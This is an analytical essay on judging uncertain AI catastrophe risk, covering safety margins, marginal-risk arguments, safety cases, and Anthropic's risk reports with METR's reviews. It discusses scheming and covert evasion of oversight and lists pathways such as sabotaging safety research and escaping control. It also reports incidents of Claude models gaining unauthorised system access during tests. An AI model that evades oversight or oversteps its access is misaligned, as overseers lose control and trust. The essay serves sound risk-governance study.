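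## Deciding whether an uncertain risk is acceptable

Even if a developer tracks warning signs well, someone must eventually compare the estimated risk with a limit and decide whether to go ahead. When the estimate may be wrong by a factor of ten, the decision can depend more on the rule for handling errors in the estimate than on the estimate itself.

### Four ways to settle an unclear case

Suppose a developer will accept at most a 0.1% chance per year that its model contributes to a catastrophe, and its best estimate of that chance is 0.02%, with a 90% range from 0.002% to 0.2%. The best estimate is below the limit, but the top of the range is above it. Assessors have four methods for handling such cases, and they can lead to different decisions.

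| Device | What it settles | Result in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | Who loses if the evidence is inconclusive | No release if the developer must prove safety, release if a regulator must prove danger |
| Safety margin | How far below the limit the estimate has to be | Fails with a margin of 10, which requires an estimate of 0.01% or less |
| Level of confidence | How sure the assessor has to be that the true risk is below the limit | Passes at 80% and fails at 95%, since the assessor is about 87% sure |
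| Marginal risk | How much the model adds to the risk from models already available | Passes if similar models are already available |

A developer that chose a decision method after seeing the risk estimate could justify either accepting or rejecting the risk. It should therefore choose the method before seeing the estimate and report which method determined the decision.

### Who has to prove it

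In the United States, a drug company has to show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, whereas a dietary supplement maker can usually sell a product until the regulator shows that it is unsafe. The burden of proof matters only when the evidence is inconclusive, as it usually is for the most serious AI risks.

Anthropic and OpenAI took on the burden of proof in 2025, when they added safeguards against biological misuse to Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent without having established that either model was dangerous enough to need them. Anthropic could still rule out some dangers. It concluded that Opus 4 did not need the next higher level of protection, and it released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day with its ordinary safeguards.

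Both companies could be cautious without giving up much. They filtered a narrow range of questions and still released the models.

For some risks, Anthropic stopped making its precautions depend on an unclear finding. By February 2026, it had promised a report on sabotage risk, the danger that a model undermines its developer's work, for every frontier model more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It said it wanted to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective assessments" of whether a model had crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research.

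Assigning the burden of proof leaves open how strong the argument has to be. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm is unlikely. It acknowledges that companies may disagree about which arguments are strong enough, and suggests that third parties should eventually judge them. It also recommends a much higher standard of evidence once AI systems do a large share of the research behind risk assessments, because a misaligned system could have manipulated the results.

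### Safety margins and confidence

Aircraft designers generally have to show that a structure can bear 1.5 times the greatest load they expect in service. Toxicologists often take the highest dose that did no harm to animals and divide it by 100. They allow one factor of ten because people may be more sensitive than animals, and another because some people are more sensitive than others.

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice also have to apply a safety margin. For each risk, they normally define measurable tiers of ability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and explain how they will use the tiers to judge whether the risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for the possibility that the model could become more capable after the assessment, that the assessment could have missed some of its abilities, and that the safeguards could work less well than expected.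 A signatory may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable with the margin included.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies choose their own acceptable level of risk under the Code, but must do so in advance, so they can't relax it just before a release. Two companies can still accept very different risks.

The Code doesn't set a size for the margin either. Suppose that improvements after release could double the risk, that weak testing could hide two thirds of it, and that attackers could double it by getting around the filters. If all three happened, the true risk would be 12 times the estimate, so a developer with a limit of 0.1% would need an estimate below about 0.008%. If each error had only a one-in-twenty chance of being at least this large, and the errors were independent, a margin of about 4.4 times would be too small only one time in twenty.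 But testers who underestimate a model's skill will probably also underestimate what people can build with it. The errors are therefore probably not independent, which makes the smaller margin hard to defend.

Safeguards can also fail without anyone attacking them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters Anthropic introduced in May 2025 did not cover these chats until April 2026. Contractors are probably less likely than anonymous users to seek a weapon, so the added risk may have been small. But a safety margin based only on how often attackers get past the filters would not have accounted for the filters being off.

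When analysts know how large their errors usually are, each margin corresponds to a level of confidence. In the opening example, the range extends a factor of ten either side of the best estimate. To be 95% sure that the true risk is below 0.1%, the developer needs a best estimate of 0.01%, a margin of 10. To be 99% sure, it needs a margin of about 26. But nobody has a record of past errors in estimating the risk of AI catastrophes, so a claim of 99% confidence may be no more reliable than a margin chosen by intuition.

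High confidence in a low estimate can also obscure most of the risk. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the yearly chance of catastrophe is one in 100,000, but thinks there is a 1% chance that the analysis is wrong and the true figure is 10%. The average is about one in 1,000. If the limit is one in 10,000, the model passes a test that requires 99% confidence that the risk is below it, even though the average risk is ten times the limit. Assessors should therefore report how high the risk would be if they were wrong, as well as how sure they are.

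### Marginal risk and small steps

A developer can also argue that its model should be judged by how much danger it adds. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, withholding a new one prevents little harm. This argument is reasonable for a single decision, but it can fail badly when every developer uses it.

Suppose the models already available create a 0.05% chance of catastrophe per year, and society would accept 0.1%. Developers then release 20 more models, each of which adds 0.01 percentage points. Each developer can truthfully say that its own model adds only a tenth of the acceptable risk, but together the new models raise the total to 0.25%.

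The argument can even excuse a large increase in risk. If two companies are about to release equally dangerous models, each can argue that its own adds no risk because the other's will be available anyway. Both then release their models without accepting responsibility for the result.

A model can add to the overall risk even if it is no worse than its rivals. Suppose each company's filters stop 90% of attackers, so that any one model helps 10% of them. If attackers can try five such models, and the filters fail independently, 41% of attackers will get help from at least one.

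Comparing every new model with the same fixed baseline keeps the comparison from becoming more lenient each time somebody releases a stronger model. Anthropic's policy does this in its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace scarce experts whom a weapons team would otherwise have to recruit, and a footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of "otherwise".

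Anthropic's policy also makes marginal arguments harder to use without disclosure. The company promises to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even if its own contribution is small. If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on a marginal argument, it must compare its safeguards with competitors', set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. These rules expose the reasoning, but they don't stop total risk from rising. That would take an industry-wide limit, which no company can enforce alone.

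### Safety cases and the spread of doubt

A **safety case** is an argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system is within an acceptable limit. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and links each to evidence.

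The main claim in a case can be much less certain than each of the claims that support it, especially when there are many of them. If the main claim depends on eight claims all being true, and an assessor is 95% sure of each, the chance that all eight are true is about 66% if the doubts are independent. To be 95% sure of the main claim, the assessor would have to be about 99.4% sure of each supporting claim.

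In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers published a safety case about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. They argued that to cause severe harm this way, a model would need to be able both to get around oversight and to understand its own situation well enough to exploit it. They built five tests of the first ability and 11 of the second, and argued that a model that does badly on them is almost certainly incapable of such harm.

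*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, a paper for the ICML machine learning conference in July 2026, describes how outside researchers then examined the case. They used a method called Assurance 2.0, in which reviewers look for reasons why a claim could be false despite the evidence for it. They found substantial new concerns that affected the scope of the case and how far decision-makers could rely on it.

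Scope matters because an argument can be right about the system it covers and still not support a release. For example, an argument about one model working alone might not hold for the same model with better tools, or for many copies working together. Someone who reads only the conclusion could easily miss these limits.

The reviewers also recommended how to conduct external reviews and what information developers should supply for them. They warned that confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can weaken a safety case that a developer writes about its own model. The loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in 2006 is a precedent. The aircraft had a safety case, but it exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the safety case had missed the main dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

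### Anthropic's chain of claims

Anthropic's risk reports use similar reasoning but have a different aim. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was meant to describe the existing level of risk, not to prove that it was below a limit. It rated the risk "very low, but not fully negligible", and Anthropic used almost the same words for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models" in April, and moved the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low" in August.

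The August rating appears in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers models up to 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal system called Model 2. The rating describes the catastrophic harm Anthropic expects from misaligned models after allowing for its safeguards. It does not measure how often models misbehave, so it could be correct even if they misbehave frequently.

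Anthropic divides this risk into three parts. Misalignment could arise by itself and cause harm in one of eight listed ways, it could arise by itself and cause harm in some other way, or somebody could engineer it deliberately. The eight ways include undermining safety research, planting flaws in code or training data to help later models, escaping the company's control, and distorting decisions in governments. For the listed ways, Anthropic breaks the risk down further:

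risk = chance that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

It applies this to three kinds of misalignment. "Pervasive" misalignment would appear in many situations, and "context-dependent" misalignment only in particular ones.

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's judgement | Would safeguards prevent catastrophic harm? |
|---|---|---|
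| Already known | Expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

Three more claims complete the argument. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving signs. Claim 7 is that the list of eight pathways is sufficient, and Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

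According to Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, these claims led Anthropic to conclude that the risk from the listed pathways was "very low", but it chose "low" as a precaution because it had become less certain. Anthropic's list of limitations fits this explanation. The company warns that models might have stronger covert abilities and recognise tests more often than it believes, that abilities might change suddenly with scale, and that context-dependent misalignment might be more harmful and harder to find.

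Uncertainty may not fully explain the change in rating. According to a news report carried by the brokerage Webull, Anthropic had seen models take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks. Mowshowitz points out that Claim 8 alone would keep the total from being "very low", since a sum can't be smaller than one of its parts. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* also called the category "sabotage", so the two ratings may not cover the same dangers. The change is therefore weak evidence that the models had become more dangerous, and is more like a safety margin added through the wording of the rating.

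Claim 1 is the weakest point in the argument. Anthropic bases Claim 3 on four kinds of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments with models it had deliberately misaligned, how it trained the new models, and an assessment of their behaviour. Anthropic judges that each kind alone makes severe pervasive misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that all four together make it "very unlikely".

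This reasoning is sound if the four kinds of evidence fail independently. In that case, if each would miss a severely misaligned model 30% of the time, all four would miss it less than 1% of the time. But a model with strong covert abilities might evade all four. If there is a 10% chance that a misaligned model can do this, the chance that all four miss it rises to almost 11%. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

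Mowshowitz accepts Claim 3 but considers the support for Claim 4 weak. He rejects Claim 6 because pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about has already escaped detection, so the safeguards are unlikely to stop it. He rejects Claim 7 because preparing for eight listed dangers does little to show that the company could handle an unlisted one. Both objections are persuasive. The objection to Claim 6 would hardly matter if Claim 3 were certain, but a model that could hide its misalignment from Anthropic's tests would probably undermine both claims.

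### What METR concluded

On 20 October 2026, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes published their view of this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

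An assessor can accept the rating and doubt the methods without contradiction. Suppose the assessor starts with a 20% chance that the risk is high, and Anthropic's methods produce a "low" rating 90% of the time when the risk is low. If the methods also produce a "low" rating 10% of the time when the risk is high, the rating reduces the assessor's estimate from 20% to under 3%. If they do so 60% of the time, the estimate falls only to about 14%. METR's agreement therefore rests largely on what it believed about the models' abilities and much less on the report.

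That basis for accepting a risk also weakens quickly. METR's review appeared more than three months after the date the report covered. If ability doubles every four months, it would have grown by a factor of about 1.7 over that time. In its policy, Anthropic accepts that an argument about misalignment may at first rely heavily on limited ability, but expects developers to add other evidence as the risk becomes harder to rule out. According to METR, that other evidence was not yet strong enough.

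METR had found similar problems in Anthropic's assessments of the risk from automated research, which is that AI could speed up AI development too much for anyone to manage. In February, Anthropic rated this risk "very low". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating. METR objected, among other things, that Anthropic relied on uncalibrated staff surveys and that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

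In August, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low", but with less confidence than before, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning should come before the risk is high.

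METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 clearly, but that more analysis would have helped in places.

### Does "cannot rule out" ever end?

Critics of precautionary safeguards are right that a company will keep adding restrictions forever if it demands certainty that a danger is absent, because nobody can prove a negative. A company can avoid this by stating how small a chance of danger it would accept, since test results can bring the estimated chance below that level. For example, suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous models and flags 10% of safe ones. If the chance that a model is dangerous starts at 50%, two independent passes reduce it to under 5%, and three reduce it to about 1%.

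Anthropic's decisions in May 2025 show that developers can sometimes rule out a danger in practice. Deciding whether a risk is acceptable becomes harder once models start failing the tests that previously provided reassurance. More tests of the same kind can't restore confidence, so the developer has to argue that its safeguards would prevent harm even if the model has the dangerous ability. That argument can also succeed or fail, so the process can reach an end.

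The objection is stronger against expensive precautions, such as stopping all development, which need better evidence than filters do. Precautions also tend to stay in place because nobody wants to be responsible for removing them. A developer should therefore say at the start which results would lead it to relax a safeguard and when it will next review that safeguard.

### What verbal ratings hide

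Words such as "very low" leave room for large disagreements. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reports that Anthropic used "very low but not negligible" to mean that the models did not pose a "significant risk" of contributing "significantly" to a later catastrophe, which is also vague.

Different readings of probability words can have a large effect when an argument combines several of them. Suppose two readers accept that severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent the harm. Both take "somewhat likely" to mean 60%, and both think unprevented misalignment would lead to catastrophe one time in ten. If one takes "very unlikely" to mean 10% and the other takes it to mean 0.1%, they will put the chance of catastrophe at one in 250 and one in 25,000 respectively. Their estimates differ by a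 factor of 100 even though they accept the same statements.

Anthropic's verbal ratings did not reliably show whether a risk was rising. In April 2026 the company thought the risk had increased, but the rating stayed at "very low" and only a phrase added to it showed the change. This weakens the argument that verbal ratings are better because numbers would be guesses and words at least show whether a risk is rising.

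The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a better system for reporting uncertainty. It uses "very unlikely" for a probability of 0 to 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" for 0 to 1%, and it reports confidence in a finding on a separate scale. For a catastrophe, even 0 to 1% is a wide range, so AI developers would need further categories for probabilities below 1%.

Keeping confidence separate from the rating would have made the August report easier to interpret. When a company raises a rating because it is less certain, readers can't tell whether the model became more dangerous, which calls for stronger safeguards, or the evidence became weaker, which calls for better tests. For automated research, Anthropic did state its lower confidence alongside the rating.

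### Developers as their own judges

The most serious objection is that the company that profits from a release also decides whether the risk is acceptable. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision. Outside review is required only when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version omits information outsiders would need to judge it. Mowshowitz notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust did not use its power to request a review of the August report.

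An honest company can also miss its own mistakes. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 records, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the search had missed some records, which contained a fourth incident. Preparing material for an outside review by METR led Anthropic to find them in August, before the review began. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

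Anthropic's defenders can point out that the company published much of the evidence against itself, including the gap in its filters. Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of the risk reports but came to value them for this reason. Voluntary disclosure is useful, but readers still can't tell how much a company has left out.

Outside reviewers reduce the problem only if they have enough access and can publish what they find. METR's October review of misalignment relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. Anthropic announced a stronger arrangement on 15 October. According to the journalist Kanehiro Akinai (2026), the company gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessors and gave up any veto over their risk analysis.

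METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is among the first results of such access. The evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. This may be a good reason, since publishing the evidence could speed up the race that the assessment is about. METR also reported that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. A second reviewer with the same access, or a regulator legally entitled to see the evidence, could check METR's reading without making the evidence public.
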